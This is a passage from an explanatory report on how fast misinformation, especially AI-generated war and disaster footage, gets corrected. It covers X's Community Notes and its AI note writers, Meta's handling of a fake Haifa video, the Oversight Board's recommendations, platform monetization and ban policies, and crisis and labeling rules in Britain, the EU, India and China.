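The baseline μ is how generous raters are in general, and i(u) is how much more or less generous a particular rater is. The algorithm infers the rater's viewpoint, f(u), from their past ratings, and f(n) measures which viewpoint the note appeals to. The product of f(u) and f(n) is positive when the two match. The remaining term, i(n), is the approval that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. X uses i(n) as the note's helpfulness score and displays the note if the score is high enough.

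Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and a not helpful rating as 0, and the baseline plus personal generosity is 0.5 for every rater. Sixteen raters have a viewpoint of −1 and four have a viewpoint of +1. All 16 rate note A helpful and the other four rate it not helpful, so 80% of its ratings are positive. Viewpoint fully explains this pattern, with f(n) at −0.5, so note A's helpfulness score is zero. Twelve of the 16 and three of the four rate note B helpful, which is 75% of each group. Approval of note B doesn't depend on viewpoint, so it scores 0.25, higher than note A despite having fewer positive ratings.

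The real model also penalizes large values, and the penalty on the helpfulness score is five times as heavy as that on the viewpoint terms. The model therefore attributes a note's ratings to broad appeal only when viewpoint explains them poorly. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) points out that the penalty also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings, which provide too little evidence to outweigh it. An accurate note may stay hidden for hours just because too few people have rated it.

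### How long do writing and rating take?

In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues timed notes from January 2023 to May 2025. Among posts that got a helpful note, the median wait for the first one was 15.3 hours. Helpful notes reached that status a median of 6.2 hours after they were written.

The two medians differ by about nine hours. That difference isn't necessarily the median writing time, but it is close to the 9.7 hours that *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* found between a post's publication and the creation of a note. Writing therefore seems to cause more of the delay than rating does, although the writing time includes the hours before any volunteer notices the post.

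| What researchers timed | Sample | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Post to creation of a note | 1,841 misleading posts | 9.7 hours |
| Creation to helpful status | Notes from January 2023 to May 2025 | 6.2 hours |
| Post to first helpful note | Notes from January 2023 to May 2025 | 15.3 hours |
| Post to display | English posts from October 2022 to June 2024 | 18.1 hours |

The 18.1-hour median comes from an earlier study of reposts by Chuai and colleagues, which covered only English posts and ended almost a year sooner. Those differences may be enough to explain the gap of nearly three hours between the two medians. The averages are much higher, at 61.4 hours in the English sample and 65.7 in the longer one, because some notes appear days after the post. Two articles describing the same data could therefore report delays of 15 hours and almost three days, if one used the median and the other the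 average.

In 2024 X redesigned its scoring system and announced that notes could appear as little as 18 minutes and 20 seconds after a post, and 14 minutes and 33 seconds after someone wrote them (Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with ‘lightning notes’*). If both figures describe the same note, its author took less than four minutes. With a half-life of two hours, about 90% of a post's views would come after a note that fast. But this is a record, and Engadget pointed out that nobody knew how often notes would appear that quickly. The 15.3-hour median already includes some notes from after the redesign.

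A typical note appears after the period when a post spreads fastest. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a later version of the study by Chuai's team, which found that only 13.5% of helpful notes had appeared by the time a post reached its half-life. They also cite a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got a helpful one. Multiplying the two results suggests that about one in a hundred posts with a proposed note displays one by its half-life, though this estimate is rough because the samples differ.

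Notes may work no better in emergencies. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) sampled popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which hit the United States in 2024. Only 10% of the claims got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. The low coverage is more worrying than the delay, which was shorter than the 65.7 hours for notes in general.

### What can a late note still prevent?

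*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., *PNAS*, 2025) tracks 40,078 posts from spring 2023 with at least one proposed note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these posts with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a displayed note whose reposts, likes, replies and views had followed almost the same course before the note appeared. Any later difference between the two is an estimate of the note's effect.

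| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The researchers stopped counting 48 hours after the note appeared, when most posts get few further reposts. The two columns differ because a note can't undo reposts that have already happened. The reduction over a post's whole life is the reduction after the note multiplied by the share of reposts still to come when the note appeared. That share was about a quarter (11.6 ÷ 46.1). Equally persuasive notes that arrived with 90% of the reposts still to come would have cut the total by about 41%.

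The small fall in views understates the benefit of notes, because people who see the post later also see the note. But the same calculation implies that about 63% of these posts' views came before the note. The average noted post had 2.73 million views, so this percentage mostly reflects very popular posts.

Chuai and colleagues matched posts that had displayed notes with similar posts that hadn't, and estimated that a note cut reposts over the next 12 hours by 62%. That is larger than Slaughter's estimate of 46%, but the two don't really conflict. The teams used different methods and time windows, and Chuai's data end a year later. In those data, the effect grew from about 25% in the program's first month to about 70% after 21 months.

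An early note seems to prevent more reposts because more are still to come and because it stops a larger share of them. Notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post cut later reposts by 68%, compared with 46% for notes that appeared after 20 to 24 hours. The reduction was also larger for posts with pictures or video than for text-only posts (64% versus 54%), which is encouraging for efforts to limit false footage. Authors deleted 17.3% of posts with displayed notes and 9.8% of posts without them.

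### Can AI shorten the wait?

X has tried to speed up both the writing and rating of notes. In November 2025 it began testing another way of combining ratings after critics complained that notes came too late, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Purnell (2026) found that the median time from writing a note to a verdict on it fell from as much as 7.5 hours in September 2025 to about five in early 2026. It's hard to tell whether the new scoring helped, because AI-written notes multiplied in the same months. The last month also looks faster than it was, because the data end on March 23 and leave out verdicts that came later.

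X announced in July 2025 that developers could connect AI programs that write notes, and it admitted the first programs that September. People still rate all the notes. The programs choose from feeds of posts that users have requested notes on or questioned in other ways, such as by asking Grok whether they are true. In June 2026 the median post was about ten hours old when it entered the smallest feed, which requires the most requests. In the largest feed the median was about three hours, though a tenth of posts arrived within nine minutes. Miller and colleagues report that only programs with a good record can use that feed.

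Li and Bakker encountered this delay when they tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which volunteers across the political spectrum rated more favorably than human notes on average. But when both a person and the AI wrote about a post, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human notes.

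The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, though. Its lead was clearest on health and conspiracy theories, where it could cite established sources, which don't exist for a clip generated ten minutes ago.

X's own program, the Community Writer, has access to the largest feed and is faster. On posts where both it and another writer proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those on display. Its notes drew 55% of all views of displayed notes, which Miller and colleagues attribute to speed, but the three-percentage-point difference between its share of displayed notes and its share of views could also come from its choice of posts.

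Before submitting a note about a picture or video, the Community Writer compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources it cites. If the note claims that the footage comes from somewhere else, a source must show exactly the same footage. This check works better for recycled clips than for new synthetic ones, which require other evidence, such as an existing fact-check.

Faster writing has not yet led to faster rating. Purnell found that the median time from writing to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. AI notes were less likely to get a verdict within two hours (12.7% against 16.3%).

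#### Who writes the notes, and who rates them?

The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator described this as power passing to a small group of hobbyists and researchers, but much of the eight accounts' output probably came from X itself, which once left note-writing to its users. X's Community Writer uses several accounts and wrote about half of the notes displayed in June.

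X has not found a similar supply of raters. de la Fuente and colleagues found that the number of ratings had stayed roughly flat for two years up to October 2025. According to Purnell, the number of new notes rose by 29% between September 2025 and February 2026. If the number of ratings stayed flat through February, the average note got about 23% fewer. AI notes also received an average of 54.8 ratings each, compared with 81.3 for human notes, so their growing share pulls the average down.

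Fewer ratings per note is not necessarily a bad sign. The Community Writer deletes notes that get poor early ratings, which saves volunteers from spending time on them. In June, its notes received only 22% of all ratings but made up more than half of the notes displayed. But 54% of the notes still undecided that month had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of appearing yet. Adding more AI writers won't help those notes and may make them harder for raters to find.

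Purnell estimates that if volunteers rated all 7,040 AI notes that were short of ratings, about 6,200 more would appear. This assumes that those notes would succeed as often as rated ones from the same writer, which is optimistic because volunteers may have ignored many of them when the post was obscure or didn't need a note. The most common complaint about unhelpful AI notes was that the post didn't need one.

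AI writers have increased the number of corrections more clearly than their speed. The daily number of newly displayed notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and in June 2026, no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that displayed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers were satisfied with the AI's version, but some may never have noticed the post.

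#### Drafts that volunteers revise

In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, in which the AI model Grok drafts a note after an experienced note writer flags a post. Volunteers then rate the draft and suggest changes, and the AI decides whether to write a new version. This should suit breaking news, since a witness or local resident could supply a fact that the AI lacks.

Collaborative notes have been slow so far. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined all 19,146 versions written by early May in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones, and those that got a verdict took longer to reach it. The suggestions improved the notes, but each new version has to collect ratings again, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned for the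 second. The median collaborative note had five raters.

Collaborative Notes are slow, but they may still be worth keeping because about three quarters of the posts involved had no other proposed note.

### A false rumor about the Los Angeles election

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X claimed that an update of about 24,000 votes had included none for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the claim to a screenshot taken during a delay in the Associated Press's automated feed, which added votes for one group of candidates 60 seconds before it added votes for the group that included Pratt. He received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than the incumbent, Karen Bass.

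X's AI drafted a collaborative note for the original viral post, which had 2.9 million views, reporting that the results included a batch in which Pratt had gained no votes while others had. The AI had checked the screenshot, which was genuine and matched what news sites had briefly shown, and so confirmed the rumor. As with some of Grok's mistakes during the 2025 Iran war, it had found real evidence for something close to the claim.

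Later versions of the note were accurate, once corrections were available online. DiResta points out that the AI can't yet contact an election official, which limits what faster drafting can achieve in the first hour of a breaking story.

By June 10, users had proposed 60 notes on 29 posts with about 25 million combined views. Fifty-one corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results, but none of these appeared. Most had plenty of ratings but not enough agreement. The two sides still disagreed even after a federal prosecutor appointed under President Trump reviewed the records and called the claim false.

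### Is broad agreement worth the wait?

DiResta argues that requiring agreement works well for scams, AI-generated images and videos out of context, because no political group has much reason to defend them. When a group is committed to a claim, the requirement lets it block a note. The requirement should therefore work fairly well for fake tsunami videos but less well for fake war footage. For example, many people wanted to believe the fake videos of Venezuelans weeping with gratitude toward Trump.

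The requirement also has benefits. In Los Angeles, it kept the AI's mistaken draft from public view, along with notes that defended the rumor. Under a simple majority vote, supporters of one side in a war could attach a note saying "this is AI" to genuine footage of an attack. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate, which suggests that the requirement works reasonably well, at least on that subject.

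De la Fuente and colleagues found that readers across the political spectrum also seem to trust the notes. They suspect that this trust depends partly on how rarely notes appear on divisive subjects, and that lowering the threshold for showing notes could erode it. If so, a lower threshold would also make the notes less persuasive. But the current threshold keeps many accurate notes from being seen. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed users 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election.

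Raters can also stop agreeing on a note after it appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 13,202 of 43,782 displayed notes (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes received a surge of new ratings once they were displayed. People with views similar to the note's author became more supportive, while people with opposing views became more hostile. Simulations suggest that the hostile ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances. Notes on posts about politics or health, and on posts by influential accounts, were the most likely to disappear.

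Some of those notes were probably removed correctly, since extra ratings can expose a mistake. Others were presumably accurate, and everyone who saw the post after they disappeared saw it uncorrected. Studies that measure the delay only up to a note's first appearance don't count this later period. The disappearances also suggest a drawback to displaying notes after fewer ratings, because X could save an hour or two but would have less evidence that the agreement among raters would last.

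### Faster corrections that already exist

Replies usually dispute a false post long before a note appears. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* examined more than 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts, using a language model to find those that disputed the post and gave a reason or evidence. The median time to the first such reply was about six minutes, and 99.4% of the posts had one before anyone wrote a note.

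The six-minute figure needs some caution because the model counted any attempt to correct the post, whether or not it was correct. A reply calling real footage fake would count. The model's classifications matched human judgments about 91% of the time, and the posts averaged around 1,200 replies each, so a few mistakes could easily make the first correction seem earlier than it was. A stricter check in the same study included only replies that linked to a fact-checking site, and about half of these came before the first note.

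Most people who scroll past a video never open the replies, so corrections posted there do little for them. These corrections could be more useful as a warning. If dozens of people reply within ten minutes that a bridge in a video has the wrong number of arches, X could send the post to experienced note writers immediately. By the time someone wrote a note, posts had an average of about 70 corrective replies, although the median was 15.5.

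Professional fact-checks may help volunteers publish notes sooner too. An analysis by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita, cited by de la Fuente and colleagues, found that notes linking to fact-checkers appeared an average of 90 minutes earlier than other notes. A ready-made verdict may save volunteers research and persuade raters more quickly. The difference may also arise because fact-checkers choose claims that are easier to agree on.

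Reusing an existing note can remove the wait. When volunteers write a note about an image or video, X can also show that note on other posts with matching media. An old clip that resurfaces in new wars could therefore carry a correction as soon as someone posts it, if X recognizes the copy. This doesn't help people who see the clip on another platform.

In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) tested whether notes from X could be useful on Bluesky, a smaller social network. They took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in late May 2026 and searched two weeks of Bluesky posts for the same claims. They found 140 of the claims (41.2%) in 916 posts. For 47.8% of these posts, a helpful note already existed on X when the Bluesky post appeared, so the correction could have been immediate. For the rest, the median wait would have been about half a day.

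The researchers also built software to match notes to posts automatically. In a separate test, 72.6% of its suggested matches were correct, so more than a quarter would have put a note on the wrong post. That is too many errors to display notes automatically during an emergency, but a person could check the suggestions much faster than they could write new notes.

Arora and colleagues studied only written claims and excluded notes that depended on an image or video, so their figures don't show how well the approach would work for footage. Copies of a clip may be easier to match than different wordings of a claim, but a note written for one copy may not suit another with a different caption. The note "this is Baghdad in 2003" corrects a post that presents the clip as Tel Aviv, but it would be misplaced on a history account's post that dates the clip correctly.

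## What do platforms change in a crisis, and what does the law require?

A Community Note appears only after volunteers who usually disagree approve it, but the company running the platform can act without them. It can send a clip to its own reviewers, show it to fewer people, warn anyone about to share it, or stop paying the account that posted it. Large platforms keep some of these options ready in a crisis protocol, a set of temporary measures that staff activate during an emergency.

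### Which measures can start before a verdict?

Extra reviewers help much less if they arrive late. Suppose users and software flag 1,000 posts an hour during a war, and reviewers can check 800. After ten hours, 2,000 posts are waiting, and a newly flagged post waits two and a half hours. If the company then adds enough reviewers to check 1,000 an hour, the backlog stays at 2,000 and each new post still waits two hours. Checking the fastest-spreading posts first would probably do more good than adding staff.

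A platform can also demote a suspicious clip, showing it to fewer people, while a fact-checker reviews it. Outside the United States, Meta does this for some posts its software flags as possible misinformation, according to the Oversight Board. Other flagged posts go to fact-checkers without being demoted, depending on the country, the language and the system that flagged them.

A platform can reverse a demotion, but a genuine video may never recover its lost audience. If interest in an event halves every two hours, a witness's video hidden for its first six hours loses 87.5% of its potential views.

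Warnings limit the spread of a genuine video less than removal does. In February 2021 TikTok introduced a banner for videos that fact-checkers had examined but could not confirm. Anyone who tried to share such a video saw a second warning and had to choose whether to cancel or share anyway. In TikTok's test, viewers shared the flagged videos 24% less often, and likes fell by 7%.

A 24% cut in shares compounds if a video spreads mainly through sharing. Suppose every 100 viewers bring in 80 new ones, who share at the same rate. The first 100 viewers then lead to a total audience of 500. With 24% fewer shares, every 100 viewers bring in about 61, and the total falls to about 255. But if every 100 viewers bring in only 40 new ones, the prompt cuts the total from 167 to 144, or 14%. The effect on total views may have been smaller still, because TikTok's recommendation software chooses much of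 what people watch.

The test predates realistic AI-generated video, but adding the banner is still much faster than reaching a verdict. A fact-checker can add it after ten minutes of inconclusive searching.

Twitter's figures from the 2020 US election show how much of an audience a fast label can reach. Between October 27 and November 11, the company labeled about 300,000 tweets as disputed or potentially misleading. Of the people who saw those tweets, 74% saw them after Twitter had added a label or warning. By comparison, only about 37% of views came after the note in Slaughter and colleagues' study of Community Notes. Twitter also estimated that people quoted the labeled tweets 29% less, partly because it showed them a warning before they shared. However, Twitter had months to prepare for an event with a fixed date and fairly predictable false claims, and platforms don't have that advantage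 with an earthquake.

Once one copy of a clip has been checked, software can apply the verdict to other copies. It typically reduces a picture to a short digital fingerprint that changes only slightly when the picture does, and treats two fingerprints as a match if they differ by less than a set amount. A strict limit misses copies with added text or a new border, but a looser one may catch different footage, or a news report that shows the clip to debunk it.

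### The Haifa video

On June 15, 2025, two days after Israel's first strikes on Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings and smoke. Overlaid text presented the 23-second clip as live footage from Haifa, a city in northern Israel where Iranian missiles were falling around that time. The page claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers. The person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The caption mixed headlines about the war with unrelated terms and hashtags.

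The video got more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated, and six users reported it a total of nine times. Meta left it up without a label. One of the six appealed to the Oversight Board, whose decision explains how each safeguard failed.

| Safeguard | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | No employee reviewed the post | Meta's software did not give the reports priority |
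| Fact-checkers | Software referred the post to them the same day, but nobody rated it | Meta flags more posts than they can review |
| Matching with rated copies | AFP's "false" rating of a very similar video did not carry over | Meta matches only identical and near-identical copies |
| "AI Info" label | None | Meta added it automatically only to still images, so the user had to disclose AI use |
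| "High Risk AI" label | None | Only Meta's in-house policy teams can add it, and nobody referred the post to them |
| Removal as dangerous misinformation | None | Meta saw no risk of imminent physical harm, and no outside partner had flagged the video |
| Action against the page | None until the Board asked about it | Meta had not investigated the accounts behind it |

Better detection would not have fixed this, because Meta's software flagged the video on the day it appeared and ordinary viewers recognized it as a fake. Nobody with the authority to act on the post reviewed it.

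The narrow matching was probably the most wasteful failure, because AFP had already checked the video. The Board suggests that the added text may have prevented a match. Yet Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) describes the video as apparently the same one that fact-checkers had identified. A "false" rating would also have led Meta to demote the post, whereas none of its three AI labels leads to demotion. The Board doesn't say when AFP reached its verdict, so we can't tell how many of the 700,000 views a match could have prevented. If the half-life was six hours and the match had come 12 hours after the post, three quarters of the audience would already have seen it.

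Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol was active throughout. The company had designated Israel under it after the attacks of October 7, 2023, and added Iran when the June war began. It also declared the war a "Trending Event" to give fact-checkers more support. But its automated moderation systems processed the Haifa video with the same models and thresholds as on any other day, and the post never reached the people mobilized under the protocol.

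Meta's policy teams reviewed the video only after the Board selected the case in November 2025. They decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent. By that reasoning, a company can avoid labeling a post by waiting long enough to review it. Versions of the video were still circulating on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post, and Meta had labeled none of the ones the Board found.

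The Board's questions led Meta to investigate the page. It disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting who was behind it, one for artificially inflating engagement, and one because the same owner already had a disabled account. That removed the page, which had been eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars program. The Board argues that enforcing these rules earlier could have prevented the harm. This seems right, and Meta can carry out such an investigation before anyone knows what happened in Haifa.

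### What the Board recommended, and how Meta replied

On March 10, 2026, almost nine months after the post, the Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. It agreed with Meta that the video could stay up, because it was unlikely to contribute to imminent violence. The ruling did not affect the post, which had disappeared with the page. Its main value lay in its seven recommendations, though WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, points out that Meta was free to reject them.

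Meta answered on May 8. The table is based on the account that Mansour, the Board's co-chair, gives in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.

| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis without relying on outside partners | Already part of its work |
| Show users provenance records wherever they exist | Partly implementing |
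| Invest in better detection of AI-generated video, audio and images | Partly implementing |
| Add provenance records and invisible watermarks to everything Meta's AI tools make | Partly implementing |
| Use the "High Risk" labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Explain the penalties for not disclosing AI use | Assessing feasibility |

On the second recommendation, Meta said it already works with experts before critical events to draw up "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims", which help it enforce its rules on a large scale. Mansour objects that this covers only crises Meta can predict. It might help with an election or an expected escalation in a long war, but a company can't review claims in advance about an explosion nobody expects.

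More frequent "High Risk AI" labels would have helped viewers of the Haifa video most directly. Mansour notes that some of the Board's earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years. Oddly, none of the Board's seven recommendations is for Meta to match copies more loosely, although the Board thought that extending ratings to very similar videos could have significantly limited the harm.

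The Board's members also disagreed about how much Meta should limit the spread of posts with a "High Risk" label. Some wanted the company to demote these posts or stop recommending them, because people might otherwise keep spreading a deceptive video. Under Meta's rules at the time, the only limit was a pop-up for users who tried to reshare the video.

By September, the Oversight Board was calling Meta's rules for deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asking the company to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026).

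On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of realistic AI-generated posts without an AI label. Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that such posts will no longer be eligible for recommendation, and that accounts that post them repeatedly may face wider restrictions. The rule covers images, video and audio. Meta's earlier guidance did not require labels on images, so a fake like the picture of Nicolás Maduro's arrest would have been exempt.

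This rule would have improved the handling of the Haifa video only if Meta had detected that the video was made with AI. Meta admits that its systems can't identify every AI-generated post, and Harrison Dupré (2026) doubts in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Meta will enforce the rule effectively. Creators can also restore a post's reach by adding the label themselves. A fake video of Haifa could then carry an accurate AI label and a false caption, and Meta's software could keep recommending it.

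### X cuts off the money

From March 3, 2026, X withholds revenue sharing for 90 days from users who post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI, but it leaves the posts up. A further violation leads to permanent exclusion from revenue sharing. X finds violations through Community Notes, metadata and other signals from AI tools, according to 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026).

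As Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) notes, this rule is narrow. It does not cover recycled war footage or an AI-generated video of a tsunami. Ian Weber's picture of Maduro would also have been exempt because it was a still image, and with 78 followers he presumably had no revenue to lose.

The early evidence is discouraging but thin. *AI Fakes About Iran-US War Swirl On X Despite Policy Crackdown* (2026), an AFP report from about a week later carried by Channels TV, quotes Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. He said the feeds he monitored were still flooded with AI-generated content about the war. One paying account's AI video of an Iranian "nuclear-capable" strike got more views than X's announcement of the crackdown. Another paying account posted a video of the Burj Khalifa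 in flames, which got more than two million views, and ignored a request from Nikita Bier, X's head of product, to label it.

These examples show that the rule didn't stop such posts, but not whether it reduced them. Measuring a reduction would require counts of AI-generated war videos before and after March 3, preferably separated by whether the accounts were in the revenue program. X did not answer when AFP asked how many accounts it had suspended. A week is also too short to judge a penalty that works mainly by discouraging future posts.

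The effect is probably weak, though, because a fake can earn more than the expected penalty. Suppose an account earns $1,000 every 90 days and has a 10% chance of getting a visible note on a fake. The expected cost of a first offense is $100, so a fake that brings in $150 is still worth posting. The 10% is invented, but a low chance is plausible because most Community Notes never appear, and people can remove the metadata that might also expose a fake.

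Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech told AFP that the policy was a reasonable countermeasure in principle, but he doubted that X could catch most offenders without penalizing innocent accounts. If a note wrongly labels genuine footage as AI-generated, the person who filmed it could lose three months' income. A witness who depends on that income may hesitate to post again.

### TikTok's ban

TikTok has a stricter rule. In June 2025 a spokesperson told CBS News that the platform doesn't allow AI-generated content showing fake authoritative sources or crisis events, and that it had removed some of the videos about the war between Israel and Iran (*AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say*). X's spokesperson referred CBS to Community Notes.

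A ban avoids one problem with Meta's approach, because the person who posts a fake can't make it acceptable by labeling it. But TikTok still has to find the video, and removing it doesn't remove copies on other platforms. The Haifa clip, for example, seems to have started on TikTok and then spread to Facebook, Instagram and X. CBS News doesn't report how many videos TikTok removed or how long they had been up, so it is unclear whether the ban works faster than a label.

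The three companies' rules therefore treat the same video differently. In spring 2026, a user could post an AI-generated video of a burning city on X with a disclosure and keep earning, or post it on Facebook with a label and keep its reach. Presenting the video as a real event on TikTok would break the rules with or without a label.

### Britain's crisis measures

Governments have begun to set their own requirements. After the false claims and riots that followed the Southport murders in 2024, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, proposed requiring platforms to prepare for crises. It published the final measures on June 9, 2026, in its *Crisis response protocol*.

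Ofcom defines a crisis as an "extraordinary situation" that seriously threatens public safety in the UK. The threat must also be highly likely to have come from, or to lead to, a significant increase in certain kinds of content on the platform. These are illegal content involving terrorism, hate, threats and harassment, or foreign interference, and abusive, hateful or violent content that is harmful to children. A local emergency can qualify, as can an event abroad that threatens people in the UK.

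The measures apply to platforms where users can see each other's posts. They cover large platforms with at least a medium risk of any of these harms, and smaller ones with a high risk. Each platform should write a protocol and choose indicators to watch, such as news reports, police information or a jump in complaints. Once the company decides that a crisis is happening or likely, it should deploy a response team "as soon as reasonably practicable". The team needs people senior enough to make decisions quickly.

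Ofcom doesn't prescribe what the team must do, but its examples include moving more moderators to the crisis, updating their guidance, searching for keywords, and having people look through trending posts. Large platforms should also open a dedicated channel for police to contact them. Officers could use it to warn a company about a trend its staff haven't yet noticed.

When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if sooner, the company should record its key decisions and assess whether the protocol worked. Ofcom treats anything longer as a matter for ordinary moderation and long-term planning. Meta's designation of Israel had lasted 20 months by the time of the Haifa video, so by that standard it was no longer a crisis response.

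Ofcom suggests that companies could log the timing of each decision. These logs would be strong evidence of how quickly platforms act, but companies don't have to publish their reviews, and they only have to send them to Ofcom if it asks.

Ofcom will treat platforms that follow its codes as complying with their legal duties, but platforms may also meet those duties in other ways. Ofcom cannot declare a crisis itself (Antoniou, 2026, *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes*). Each company decides for itself, although it should take account of any formal notice Ofcom issues on a minister's instructions. Two platforms could therefore disagree about whether the same riot is a crisis.

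The government put the changes before Parliament on June 18, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government laid draft amendments to Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes* (2026). Parliament has 40 days to reject them, and Ofcom's *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* (2026) provides for a further 21 days before they take effect. The changes could not have taken effect before mid-August, and probably took longer because long parliamentary breaks don't count toward the 40 days. The online safety minister announced a further package, aimed at child sexual abuse, grooming, terrorism and other illegal content, in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026).

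#### Why most false footage falls outside

Full Fact and other groups asked Ofcom to include misinformation. Several also wanted the definition of a crisis to cover environmental disasters and pandemics. Ofcom replied that the Online Safety Act gives it no power to go beyond illegal content and content harmful to children.

The measures usually wouldn't cover a fake video of a tsunami, because it doesn't threaten or incite anyone. The same goes for the picture of Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, even though it stopped trains. The measures probably wouldn't cover the Haifa video either. They fit other material from Southport better, such as the AI-generated songs urging people to "hunt down" particular groups.

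A few fakes could count as foreign interference, depending on whether a foreign state is behind them and why they were made. That is often harder to find out than whether the footage is real. Researchers needed months to trace the fake video of Evin Prison to a network probably linked to the Israeli government, and a moderator can't do that in an hour.

The measures may still help indirectly, because a team that a company assembles for a riot can also look at false footage that isn't illegal. The team would do so under the company's own rules, and Ofcom could not use these measures to object if the team ignored such footage.

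### The EU and India

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further in principle. Article 36 applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The European Commission can then require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat and to take measures against it. Those measures could include changing recommendation software or prominently marking deepfakes, even if the footage is legal.

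The Commission can use this power only on a recommendation from the board of national regulators, and that procedure is unlikely to finish within the first hours of an emergency. Each platform chooses its own measures, and the requirements last up to three months, renewable once for the same length. The board began work only in February 2024, so the Commission could not use this power when the war in Gaza began in October 2023. It sent ordinary requests for information to X, Meta and TikTok instead.

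Article 48 suits the first hours better because it concerns preparation. It lets the Commission encourage platforms to draw up voluntary crisis protocols, which could include displaying official information prominently and naming an emergency contact. Both articles are in force, but a protocol under Article 48 exists only if companies agree to one.

Since February 20, 2026, India has required platforms to remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or a notice from an authorized official. The previous limit was 36 hours.

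| | Britain | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that action is needed | The platform | The Commission, on regulators' recommendation | A court or authorized official |
| What it covers | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Any significant contribution to a serious threat | Unlawful content |
| How fast platforms must act | As soon as reasonably practicable | By a date the Commission sets | Within three hours of the order |
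| Who chooses the measure | The platform | The platform | The order requires removal |

The three hours start when the platform receives the order, and the clip may have been spreading for much longer. Suppose an official takes nine hours to issue the order, the clip's half-life is six hours, and the platform uses all the time it has. Under the old 36-hour limit, the platform would remove the clip 45 hours after it was posted, when more than 99% of the views had already happened. Under the new limit, it would remove the clip after 12 hours and 75% of the views. That is a real improvement, but if the official took only three hours, just 50% of the views would happen before removal. If the official still took nine hours and the half-life were two hours, 98% of the views would happen before removal, and the new deadline would achieve almost nothing.

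### Laws that require AI labels

India's 2026 rules also require clear labels on realistic AI-generated content. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and take technical steps to check the answer. China has imposed similar duties on platforms since September 2025. Platforms there check file metadata for hidden labels and mark posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated, depending on the evidence. The weaker markings are useful in breaking news because platforms can apply them before anyone is certain.

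In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. Both duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving providers of existing generators until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. The disclosure duty exempts personal, non-professional use. Weber was in Spain when he made his picture of Maduro, but he made it to see whether it would go viral, so he might well have been exempt.

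California passed a law in 2025 requiring large platforms, starting January 1, 2027, to show users the provenance data attached to a file and to stop knowingly stripping it out. This would address a common reason provenance records disappear, at least for files that still have them when uploaded.

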